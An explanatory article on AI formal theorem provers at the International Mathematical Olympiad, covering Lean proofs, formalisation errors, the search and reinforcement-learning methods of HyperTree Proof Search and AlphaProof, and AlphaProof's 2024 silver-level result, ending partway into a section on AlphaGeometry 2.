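# Formal theorem provers at mathematical olympiads, and whether their search is goal-directed in the sense that matters for risk

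## What does it mean to prove an olympiad problem in a form a computer can check?

A formal prover is a program that writes mathematical proofs in a language that lets another program check every step. The best-known public test for such programs is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind ran a system built around a prover called AlphaProof on that year's problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's score as equivalent to a silver medallist's. By 2026 developers were claiming perfect scores.

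These programs search for proofs by generating candidate steps, testing them with a checker, and spending more effort where the results look promising. Writers on AI risk worry about systems that choose actions for their outcomes, and a prover's search fits that description at least on the surface. Whether it fits in the sense that matters for risk depends on how the provers work, which in turn depends on the contest and the proof language.

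### The contest

The IMO began in Romania in 1959. The 2026 contest, held in Shanghai in July, had 666 contestants from 117 countries, according to *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026) by the Mathematical Association of America, which organises the US team. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country sends up to six students, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants may use pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each problem is scored from 0 to 7 in whole points, so a perfect total is 42.

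The jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem before the contest. Afterwards a team's leaders and the host's coordinators read each script independently, then meet and agree on a score.

Medal thresholds change every year because the jury sets them to suit that year's spread of scores. The regulations cap medals at half the number of contestants, unless two thirds of the jury vote for more, and set a ratio of roughly 1:2:3 for gold, silver and bronze. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, notes that since 2015 jury members have voted on charts that show how many medals each option would give but not the underlying scores, to leave less room for self-interest. The 2026 cut-offs gave 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes, slightly more than half the field. The thresholds below come from the official table in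 IMO's *Results* and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A score of 28, from four complete solutions and no points on the other problems, was one point short of gold in 2024 and 2026 and the lowest silver score in 2025. Medal colour depends on how a score compares with those of that year's students, so it is a poor measure for comparing machines across years.

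### Why an answer is not enough

A correct final answer earns little on its own at an olympiad. In *Remarks on English*, a guide to writing up solutions, Chen (2020) describes the unspoken scale: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny slip, and 5 for a small gap outside the main idea. The scale then skips to 2 or 1 for real but incomplete progress.

One of his examples, from the 2014 USA Mathematical Olympiad, shows what a full solution has to contain. The polynomial x⁴ + ax³ + bx² + cx + d has four real roots x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and b − d is at least 5. The task is to find the smallest possible value of (x₁² + 1)(x₂² + 1)(x₃² + 1)(x₄² + 1). The answer is 16. A solution must show that the product can equal 16. Setting all four roots to 1 shows this, because the product is then 2⁴ = 16 and b − d is 6 − 1 = 5. The solution must also show that the product can never be smaller. This follows because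 the product equals (b − d − 1)² + (a − c)², which is at least 4² = 16.

A student could guess that equal roots give the best case and write down 16 without knowing why nothing smaller is possible. Chen's test for lost points is whether someone who had not solved the problem could have written the same words. Markers apply that test by judgement, which is hard to automate. Hubert and colleagues say that the usual substitutes, for language models that reason in ordinary prose, are checking the final answer or comparing the reasoning with a reference proof, using systems that nobody can fully trust. A formal language removes the need for judgement about whether each step follows.

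### A very small proof in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with a program that checks them. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can use. The example here is adapted from one in *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's official textbook.

```
theorem tiny (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
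  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The first bracket introduces two propositions, `a` and `b`, which can be any claims. The next two brackets assume that both are true and name their proofs `ha` and `hb`. The claim to be proved, "a and b and a", comes after the statement's last colon, with `∧` for "and". The word `by` marks the start of a list of commands.

The command that follows, `sorry`, is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean still processes the file and warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. This lets people sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later, but a fair test of a prover must reject any submission that contains the placeholder.

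To prove the theorem, one replaces `sorry` with tactics. A tactic is a command that changes the proof state, which lists the known facts and the goals left to prove. The state starts with the facts `ha` and `hb` and the single goal `a ∧ b ∧ a`. Five tactics complete the proof.

| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | splits the "and" into two subgoals | `a`, and `b ∧ a` |
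| `exact ha` | closes the goal `a` with the known fact | `b ∧ a` |
| `apply And.intro` | splits the remaining "and" | `b`, and `a` |
| `exact hb` | closes the goal `b` | `a` |
| `exact ha` | closes the goal `a` | none |

If the second line were `exact hb`, Lean would reject it on the spot, because `hb` proves `b` and the current goal is `a`.

The tactics are instructions for building a proof. As they run, Lean assembles a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument. In this case the term packs `ha`, `hb` and `ha` together in that order. The kernel, the small core of Lean, then checks that the term is a proof of the statement. It either accepts the term or rejects it, with no credit for style or for a nearly correct proof. A shorter script, `apply And.intro ha` followed by `exact And.intro hb ha`, builds the same term, so the kernel's result doesn't depend on how someone found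 the proof.

This arrangement suits AI systems well. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a program of any complexity can search for proofs while users trust only the kernel, because the program has to deliver its result in the kernel's own language. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic leads at worst to a confusing error message, never to a wrong proof. Users don't need to trust a neural network that proposes tactics either. In its strict form, this guarantee holds only for proofs that users export and check separately. Without that step, they also rely on the parts of Lean that translate typed text into kernel terms, and in every case they rely on the computer itself.

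### What the kernel does not check

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It never receives the problem as the jury wrote it. Someone has to translate the problem into Lean first, a job known as formalisation, and a mistake there passes straight through. (Autoformalisation is the same job done by a model.)

The polynomial problem shows how this can happen. A Lean theorem has to assert something, so "find the smallest value" has to become "the smallest value is 16", which includes the answer. If a careless translator writes only that the product is at least 16, a prover can prove the statement and the kernel will accept the proof, but the theorem omits half of the problem, which is to show that the product can equal 16. If the translator writes "at least 1" by mistake, the theorem becomes trivial, because every factor is at least 1 whatever the roots are. Other errors make the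 theorem false, which looks like a failure of the prover. For example, without the condition that b − d is at least 5, four roots of 0 give a product of 1, so the claim "at least 16" is false and no amount of search will find a proof.

A formal statement that mistranslates the original problem is still a well-defined piece of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues made use of this when they trained AlphaProof on machine-translated problems, where even a bad translation gave the prover practice at proving or disproving something. In a contest, the same bad translation would make the result worthless. Lean can verify that the proof is correct, but a person who understands both the formal statement and the original problem has to judge whether they match.

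Some problems are also hard to state in Lean. Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their collection of past IMO problems because Mathlib's coverage of olympiad-style geometry is limited.

### Why finding a proof is a search problem

Checking a proof is mechanical, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes finding one as a search for a path through logical space from known facts to the claim. In Lean, the search usually runs backwards from the claim. Each tactic leads to a new proof state, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The possible sequences of tactics form a tree, with the original theorem at the root and a branch for every tactic.

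If a prover considered just 20 tactics at each step, the tree would contain about ten trillion ten-step sequences. In practice the number of options has no fixed limit, because a tactic is a piece of text that can contain any mathematical expression. A prover therefore has to come up with its moves, whereas a chess program can list every legal one. Hubert and colleagues illustrate Lean with the tactic `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which names the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This is the decisive step in a classical proof that there are infinitely many primes, but nothing in the theorem's statement suggests the number n! + 1.

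Lample, Lachaux and colleagues also point out in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Meta AI, 2022) that when every tactic tried on a goal fails, the failures give no information about which untried tactics to try next.

Success at a single step is not much more informative. Lean's textbook gives the example of the goal 2 + 3 = 5, which Lean can prove in one step. Lean also accepts the tactic `generalize 3 = x`, which replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number x. The goal is then 2 + x = 5, which can't be proved because it is false for every x except 3. A valid tactic can therefore turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Even closing a subgoal can be wasted work if the tactic that created it also created a false one. Only an empty list of goals shows that the proof is complete, and in a long proof the list may not be empty until the last line.

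### Learning where to look

Provers handle this by learning from experience which branches are worth exploring. A policy is a neural network that takes a proof state and proposes a short list of plausible tactics. A value function takes a proof state and estimates how promising it is, such as the chance of finding a proof from there or the number of steps remaining. Lean doesn't measure progress towards a proof, so the prover relies on this estimate instead. If the estimate is too optimistic, the search can spend hours on the wrong branch.

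Tree search uses these guesses to decide what to try next. HyperTree Proof Search repeats three steps. It starts at the theorem and follows the tactics that currently look best until it reaches unexplored goals. It then samples new tactics for those goals from the policy and runs them in Lean. Finally, it scores the resulting goals with the value function (Lample and colleagues call theirs a critic) and passes the scores back up the tree, so the next round starts with better estimates.

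The passing back has to respect the logic of proof. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but a tactic works only if every subgoal it creates has a proof. Computer scientists call a structure of this kind an AND–OR tree. Lample and colleagues read each value as a probability of success and multiply across subgoals:

v(goal) = v(subgoal 1) × v(subgoal 2) × …

If a tactic leaves two subgoals with values 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.45, so a tactic that leaves one subgoal at 0.6 ranks higher. A solved goal counts as 1. A goal at which every sampled tactic has failed counts as 0, which makes the product 0 for the tactic that produced it. Multiplying the values assumes that the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A tactic's score is the average of these products over all the rounds that used it, and the search weighs that score against the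 probability the policy initially gave the tactic.

The networks improve through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. For a prover, the reward comes from Lean, so no human has to know the proof beforehand. When a search succeeds, the policy trains on the tactics in the finished proof, and the value function trains on the record of which goals the search solved or abandoned.

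The combination comes from board games. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with a policy and a value function guiding a tree search, and reached superhuman strength in all three. HyperTree Proof Search adapted this design to proofs with two main changes. It sampled its moves from a language model, since no list of legal tactics exists. It also explored all the subgoals of a tactic at once, because a prover has to deal with every subgoal, whereas a game program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies. After seven days of training, the system had proved 139 of 327 practice statements in Lean, against 100 for GPT-f, an earlier prover from OpenAI. That 42% somewhat overstates its ability, because it attempted the same statements repeatedly during training, about 250 times each in the first day alone. On unseen high-school competition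 problems, with 64 attempts at each, its best version proved 41%, against GPT-f's 36.6%.

A chess program can practice indefinitely by playing itself from the same starting position, but a prover needs a supply of different theorems to attempt. The training set that Lample and colleagues drew from Mathlib contained about 24,000.

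## How does AlphaProof search for a proof?

AlphaProof follows the AlphaZero design, as HyperTree Proof Search did, but on a much larger scale. It trained on about 80 million formal statements, and it could keep training while it worked on a single hard problem. Hubert and colleagues published the full method in November 2025, more than a year after the system's olympiad result.

### Proving as a series of moves

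AlphaProof treats proof search as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is Lean's proof state, which the network receives as text, and an action is one tactic, also text. Lean runs the tactic and rejects it if it causes an error, runs past a time limit, contains the `sorry` placeholder or builds a term that doesn't type-check. Otherwise Lean returns the next state. Each attempt at a statement, called an episode, ends when AlphaProof proves the statement, disproves it or exhausts its budget.

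Every tactic earns a reward of −1, and finishing the proof earns no bonus. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a state that needs five more tactics has a return of −5. A system that maximises its return therefore looks for short proofs.

"Short" here means using few tactics, however much work each one does. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues includes a two-tactic proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO. The problem is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ is less than 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. AlphaProof's first tactic uses a standard inequality about weighted averages to bound the product of powers by a² + b² + c² + d². Its second tactic proves the remaining polynomial inequality by calling `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic that searches for arithmetic proofs automatically, with a few hints. The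 return is −2, even though the second tactic involves a long calculation.

### How a split goal is scored

When a tactic leaves several independent subgoals, Hubert and colleagues scored the resulting state by the minimum of the subgoals' returns, which is the return of the longest branch. Adding the returns would have counted every tactic in the finished proof.

The choice can change which tactic looks better. Suppose tactic A leaves two subgoals that need 3 and 7 more tactics, while tactic B leaves one subgoal that needs 9.

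| | Tactics still needed | Return with the minimum | Return with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic A | 3 and 7 | −1 − 7 = −8 | −1 − 3 − 7 = −11 |
| Tactic B | 9 | −1 − 9 = −10 | −1 − 9 = −10 |

With the minimum, A is better. With the sum, B is better, because its proof is one tactic shorter overall.

Hubert and colleagues say they use the minimum because it encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. A tactic that leaves two subgoals needing five tactics each has a return of −6, while one that leaves subgoals needing one and nine tactics has a return of −10. If the returns were summed instead, both tactics would have a return of −11.

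The rule also means AlphaProof isn't really minimising the total number of tactics in a proof. If every tactic split its goal in two until the tactics at the tenth level closed all the remaining goals, the proof would contain 1,023 tactics and still have a return of −10. An easy subgoal doesn't lower the return when there is a harder one beside it. In HyperTree Proof Search, which multiplied probabilities of success, every uncertain subgoal a tactic created lowered that tactic's score.

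### The network

A single neural network with 3 billion parameters supplies both the policy and the value function. It is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the proof state into an internal representation. The decoder uses this representation to write tactics, six at a time, while a smaller component estimates the return as a probability distribution over 64 ranges of values.

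### Choosing where to look next

Each round of the search follows the highest-scoring tactic from state to state until it reaches a state that it has not yet expanded. With the constants that Hubert and colleagues list in the supplement, the score of a tactic a is:

score(a) = 0.99^(T(a) − 1) + c · p(a)^(1/200) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

where c = 0.001 + ln((N + 3201) / 3200)

T(a) is the current estimate of how many tactics the proof still needs if it goes through a. N is the number of visits to the state, n(a) is the number of those visits in which the search chose a, and p(a) is the probability the policy gave to a.

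The first term measures how promising the tactic looks. It equals 1 when a single tactic would finish the proof and shrinks by 1% for every further tactic. Tactic A from the example above, with 8 tactics to go, gets 0.932, and tactic B, with 10, gets 0.914.

The second term is a bonus for tactics that the search has tried less often. Suppose the search has visited the state 100 times and chosen A 90 times and B 10 times. The constant c is then about 0.032. If the policy's part of the formula counts as 1 for both, A scores 0.936 in total and B scores 0.943, so the search tries B next even though B's estimate is worse. This protects against a mistaken estimate, because a few more visits to B will show whether its branch is better than it looked.

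The exponent of 1/200 makes the policy's probabilities nearly equal, turning 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.001 into 0.966. Once the policy has proposed a tactic, the probability it assigned therefore hardly affects how often the search tries that tactic. The policy shapes the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree.

For a tactic that the search has never followed, AlphaProof uses the network's estimate for the current state plus a penalty of 32 tactics. If the network estimates that 10 more tactics are needed, an untried one starts at 42, which makes its first term 0.66. On the same assumption about the policy's part, and if the estimates did not change, the search would follow a tactic with an estimate of 10 about 85 times before it tried a sibling. These constants make the search go deep along a good line before it tries alternatives.

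### Expanding the tree

When a round reaches an unexpanded state, the policy samples six tactics, Lean runs them, and the system discards the invalid ones. If two tactics lead to states that differ only in the names or order of their hypotheses, the system keeps only the tactic with the better combination of short text and fast execution. It then updates the values along the path using the network's estimate for the newly expanded state.

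Limiting the search to six tactics per state keeps the tree manageable, with about 60 million possible ten-step sequences. But the six may not include the one tactic the proof needs.

AlphaProof reduces that danger with progressive sampling, which adds another six tactics to a state that the search keeps coming back to. It does so whenever

(times sampled so far) ≤ 0.01 · N^0.6

With these constants, a state gets its second batch of tactics after about 2,150 visits, its third after about 6,800 and its fourth after about 13,400. A search of 4,000 rounds, the limit Hubert and colleagues used in several of their tests, would therefore consider at most 12 tactics for the first step of the proof. Most states deeper in the tree would never get more than their first six.

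### Working on several subgoals

When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the environment creates a separate state for each one and fills in the proofs of the others with a temporary placeholder. The split becomes an AND node in the search tree, where the search chooses which subgoal to work on next.

Among the subgoals of a split, AlphaProof skips those it has already proved and favors the one that looks hardest. It replaces the first term of the score with 1 minus that term, so a longer estimated proof gives a higher score. The new term is 0.020 for a subgoal that needs 3 more tactics and 0.059 for one that needs 7. Favoring the hardest subgoal makes sense because one unprovable subgoal makes the whole split useless, and it is better to find that out early. It also fits the return, which depends only on the hardest subgoal.

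At AND nodes, Hubert and colleagues multiply the bonus for less-visited options by 64, so the search favors the harder subgoal only slightly. If the estimates in this example never changed, the harder subgoal would get about 55 of the first 100 visits.

AlphaProof also differs from AlphaZero in that it never has to commit to a move. A chess program must make a move, and its next search starts from the new position. A prover has no opponent to change the position, and it can save any proof state and return to it later. AlphaProof therefore grows one tree for the whole attempt and can drop a line of argument after thousands of rounds in favour of one near the root. What it tries in Lean has no lasting effect until the search ends.

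The temporary placeholders are a possible weak point because they let Lean accept a step while other goals are still open. Hubert and colleagues therefore rechecked every finished proof with the standard Lean program, as a complete file containing the original statement. They also confirmed that each proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

### Learning from people first

Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times. It then trained on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. From these pairs it learned to write valid Lean tactics, and the structure of the same proofs gave the value function its first estimates of how many steps remain.

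The Mathlib stage was cheap. It took about 10 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

### Eighty million problems

Reinforcement learning needed far more statements than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues adapted Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean.

The translator that would supply AlphaProof's training problems was first trained on about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. It then practised on problems that already had a trusted Lean version. Each time it produced a new version, a low-compute run of AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent. Successful translations were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

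The final translator was useful but unreliable. On 50 past IMO problems, a panel of Lean experts judged 60% of its translations correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements.

The pipeline translated each of about 1 million problems many times, producing about 80 million formal statements. Many problems asked for an answer, such as "find all n", so the pipeline inserted plausible answers, some of which would be wrong. The process took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

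### Prove it or disprove it

A collection like this contains many false statements, and time spent trying to prove them would be wasted. AlphaProof's training therefore assigned each attempt at random, with equal probability, to either proving the statement or disproving it. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, so a special tactic turns "every number has this property" into "some number lacks it", and the search then continues as usual.

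Hubert and colleagues call the program that hands out these tasks the matchmaker. It records recent attempts at each statement and uses them to decide what is worth trying. Their supplement gives the weights.

| Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than 8 times, or sometimes solved and sometimes not | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
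| Disproved | 0 |

Most of the effort therefore goes to statements at the edge of the system's ability. The matchmaker also sets the search budget, which starts at 250 rounds and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to a limit of 16,000. Eight failures raise it to about 880 rounds, and reaching the limit takes 27. This keeps searches short for easy statements and allows longer ones for statements the system has repeatedly failed on.

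### What the network learns from

Many copies of the search run in parallel and send their finished proofs and disproofs to a central program that updates the network. The policy learns to predict the tactic that the finished proof used in each state, and the value function learns to predict the return, which is the length of the longest remaining branch. A tenth of the training examples still come from Mathlib, and the rest come from AlphaProof's own proofs.

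The network never trains on failed searches, though the matchmaker counts them. The reward of −1 affects the policy only indirectly. The policy imitates the tactics that succeeded, while the reward shapes the value function, which steers later searches towards proofs with short branches. The policy then imitates those proofs.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a small fraction of the statements. It also needed less search, because training had improved the network's first suggestions. The final network solved about 30% of a collection of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search per problem, while early versions could not solve that many even with far more rounds.

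### Training on one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof used what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. This method trains a copy of the network specifically for one target problem, rather than running one long search with a fixed network. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) first described it publicly, in a paragraph saying that the system had trained on variations of the contest problems while attempting them, and the later paper by Hubert and colleagues gives the details.

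A Gemini model first writes variants of the target in Lean. Its instructions include examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, which illustrate familiar ways of approaching a hard problem. The model might simplify the statement, generalise it, propose a lemma or look for an analogy. A separate program makes systematic small changes to the hypotheses and the goal. Lean checks that each variant is a well-formed statement, but nobody checks whether it is true or useful. The system then generates more variants from promising ones, such as those whose text closely resembles the target. After up to 15 such rounds, hundreds of thousands of variants remain once duplicates are removed.

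AlphaProof then copies the fully trained network and repeats the main training loop on this collection, with the target included. The matchmaker assigns variants to prove or disprove, and the copy trains on every success. The search budget rises faster than in the main phase. It starts at 125 rounds and doubles with each failure, reaching 16,000 rounds after seven failures.

Meanwhile, AlphaProof keeps retrying the target with the updated network. Once it proves the target, it stops working on the target and its variants.

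In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion among Lean users shortly after the announcement, Rute (2024) suggested why this might work. Separate searches for the same proof share no information, so each one repeats the others' mistakes. Branches of a single tree share their opening steps but little else. If one branch gets stuck on a subgoal, another that meets a similar subgoal will probably get stuck too. Training changes the network that guides every branch, so a trick that worked in one branch can then be used in all of them. Rute knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that had used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem.

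He also passed on examples of variants from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. A variant might restrict a claim about all numbers to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some bound. A proof of the restricted claim doesn't prove the original, but its tactics may help to do so.

### What more computation buys

Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past IMO problems: 107 in algebra, 77 in combinatorics and 74 in number theory. Experts at the company formalised these by hand, so errors by the automatic translator could not affect the test itself. In the table below, the two smaller budgets are for tree search alone, and the two larger ones are for test-time reinforcement learning. Each budget is an average per problem and excludes the main training.

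| Budget per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% | 58.3% |

AlphaProof remained weak at combinatorics even with longer searches and training on variants. The largest budget, 360,000 times the smallest, raised the solve rate only from 11.2% to 20.3%, or from eight or nine problems to about fifteen. The paper doesn't establish why combinatorics stayed weak, but poor training material is plausibly part of the reason, since the translator got only a third of its combinatorics test problems right.

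The table is weaker evidence for test-time reinforcement learning than it may seem, because the step from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days both changes the method and multiplies the computation by 100. The headline results do not include plain tree search at 50 TPU-days for comparison. Between the two tree-search budgets, each tenfold increase in computation added about 4 percentage points to the overall rate. With test-time reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase added between 4 and 5 percentage points.

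We can't tell from these figures whether plain search would have kept improving at the same pace or levelled off soon after 12 hours. If it would have levelled off, the extra training made the difference. The best evidence for the training comes from algebra, where the gain per tenfold increase rose from about 3 points to about 7 when the method changed. In number theory, it fell.

More compute also raised the solve rate on 189 problems from the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, from 27.9% at the smallest budget to 56.1% at the largest. The best earlier system in the comparison had solved 5.3%. However, the solve rate for geometry fell from 39.5% to 30.0% between 12 TPU-hours and 50 TPU-days. The set has only 20 geometry problems, so this is a difference of about two problems.

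These rates come from the developer's own tests. Lean checks whether each proof is valid, so the marking is not in doubt, but Lean cannot show whether the network was trained on the problem. Hubert and colleagues excluded all Lean code from the first stage of training and removed from the translated collection any problems that resembled the test problems. They acknowledge that the general training text may have included ordinary-language solutions to some past problems.

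Outsiders can check the proofs in the paper, with some effort. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a Lean user reported that one of the Putnam proofs produced an error, and another user traced the error to a tactic that had since changed. Wieser (2025), one of the paper's authors, explained where to find the matching version of Lean. He added that the team had deliberately released the Putnam proofs only as a PDF because they worried that published solutions could leak into the training data of later systems.

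### Calling AlphaProof as a tool

By 2026 Google DeepMind was also using AlphaProof inside a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). In this system, a general language model writes the outline of a proof in Lean and leaves gaps for the difficult steps. The model can send those gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that the outline contains a false claim.

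In one example, AlphaProof and a language model worked on a problem from a list of open questions by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. AlphaProof filled three of the four gaps in an early outline of the proof but failed on the last, which contained most of the difficulty. The language model then broke that step into smaller lemmas and revised the outline several times, after which AlphaProof proved all six remaining pieces. AlphaProof can split a goal with a tactic during its own search, but the new intermediate claims that were decisive here came from the language model.

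The full system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the same nine to a simpler agent that had only the language model and Lean's error messages. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This shows that by 2026 a general language model with access to Lean could find these proofs without AlphaProof's specially trained search. The comparison covers only problems the full system had already solved, so it can't show which approach would solve more of the other 344.

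## How was the silver-level score of 2024 reached?

In July 2024, two programs worked on that year's six IMO problems. AlphaProof attempted the five problems outside geometry and solved three. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Each proof earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. That was one point short of the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind.

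| Problem | Subject | Task | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find all real α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n (⌊x⌋ is x rounded down) | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all pairs of positive integers a, b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
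| 3 | Combinatorics | Prove that a sequence which counts its own earlier terms becomes periodic in its odd or its even places | Unsolved | – |
| 4 | Geometry | Prove that two angles in a figure add up to 180° | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters | Unsolved | – |
| 6 | Algebra | Find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take, for functions f that obey a certain rule | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

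Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. The two unsolved problems earned no points, because a prover that outputs only complete proofs has little chance of partial credit.

### What people did before the search

Hubert and colleagues describe a protocol set in advance, under which the team stopped AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings before the organisers released the problems. Test-time reinforcement learning still changed the network during the run, but by a fixed procedure. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. The team gave the geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib lacked basic notions such as incircles.

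Where a problem asked for an answer, the experts left it blank. Problem 1 became an equation with the set of all suitable α on the left and a blank on the right. This mattered to Lean users because a statement containing the answer gives away part of the problem. *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the result on the Lean users' forum, and someone soon asked whether the team had supplied the answers. It had not, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if it had.

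Problem 5 was the hardest to translate. A snail starts in the top row of a grid and tries to reach the bottom row. Whenever it meets a monster, it returns to the top and remembers where the monster was. A formal version has to define a strategy, a rule that chooses each new path based on what earlier attempts revealed. It also has to define what it means for a strategy to succeed against every possible arrangement of monsters. The experts tried for a day without success.

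### Guessing the answers

Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 asked for an answer, but AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a complete statement. The team therefore used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to generate 500 candidate answers to each problem. Gemini could run Python programs and was given worked examples in its prompt. The team tuned this step to include the right answer somewhere in the list, even if many others were wrong, and the list did include it for all four problems.

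AlphaProof then tried to disprove each candidate answer with a tree search of at most ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

The likely reason for the difference is that a single example can refute most wrong answers to the first two problems. Suppose the candidate for Problem 1 is "all integers". With α = 1 and n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2, so the candidate is wrong. (The right answer is the even integers.) Suppose the candidate for Problem 2 is "all pairs of equal numbers". With a = b = 2 the greatest common divisor is 2ⁿ + 2, which keeps growing. (The only pair that works is a = b = 1.)

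Problem 6 concerns functions on the rational numbers for which, whatever x and y are, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the smallest number c such that, for every function f that obeys the rule, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. One example is enough to refute a candidate of 1. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x obeys the rule, and its sum f(r) + f(−r) takes two values, 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. But to refute a candidate of 10, AlphaProof would have to prove that some smaller number is enough for every such function. That is most of the original problem, and ten minutes of search would rarely be enough, so the filter alone can't have singled out the right answer.

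### Three proofs and two failures

Each of the three successful proofs took two to three days of elapsed time, with many chips running test-time reinforcement learning in parallel.

The proofs looked odd to experienced Lean users. In the discussion that Wieser began, Floris van Doorn pointed out that the proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as "(10)+2". Induction normally proves a claim for all whole numbers by going from each one to the next, so applying it to a fixed number is pointless. The substantive argument is all in the first case, and the second case is trivial. AlphaProof's reward penalizes every tactic, but its search stops at the first complete proof it finds, so useless steps can remain. Human experts wrote the explanatory comments in the published proofs.

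In February 2026, in the later discussion with Wieser about the full paper, a reader also asked why one of its figures marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper prints AlphaProof's proof of it. Nobody had replied by the end of that month. The figure reports benchmark tests, and the contest used a version of AlphaProof from July 2024, so a later run may have failed to find the proof again, which would mean that the score of 28 depended partly on luck.

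Some forum users were surprised that the failures were in combinatorics, where a computer can count cases and simulate games. Wieser answered that simulating a game may suggest a good strategy but proves nothing unless it covers everything the opponent could do. In Problem 5, the opponent is the arrangement of monsters on a grid with more than 2,000 rows and columns.

### How AlphaGeometry 2 works

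Many geometry problems require adding a point to the figure. To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, a textbook may add the midpoint D of BC. Choosing D takes some insight, but the rest of the proof is routine. Triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal.

AlphaGeometry 2 divides the work in the same way. A language model proposes extra points to add to the diagram, and a symbolic engine, DDAR, makes the deductions (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*).

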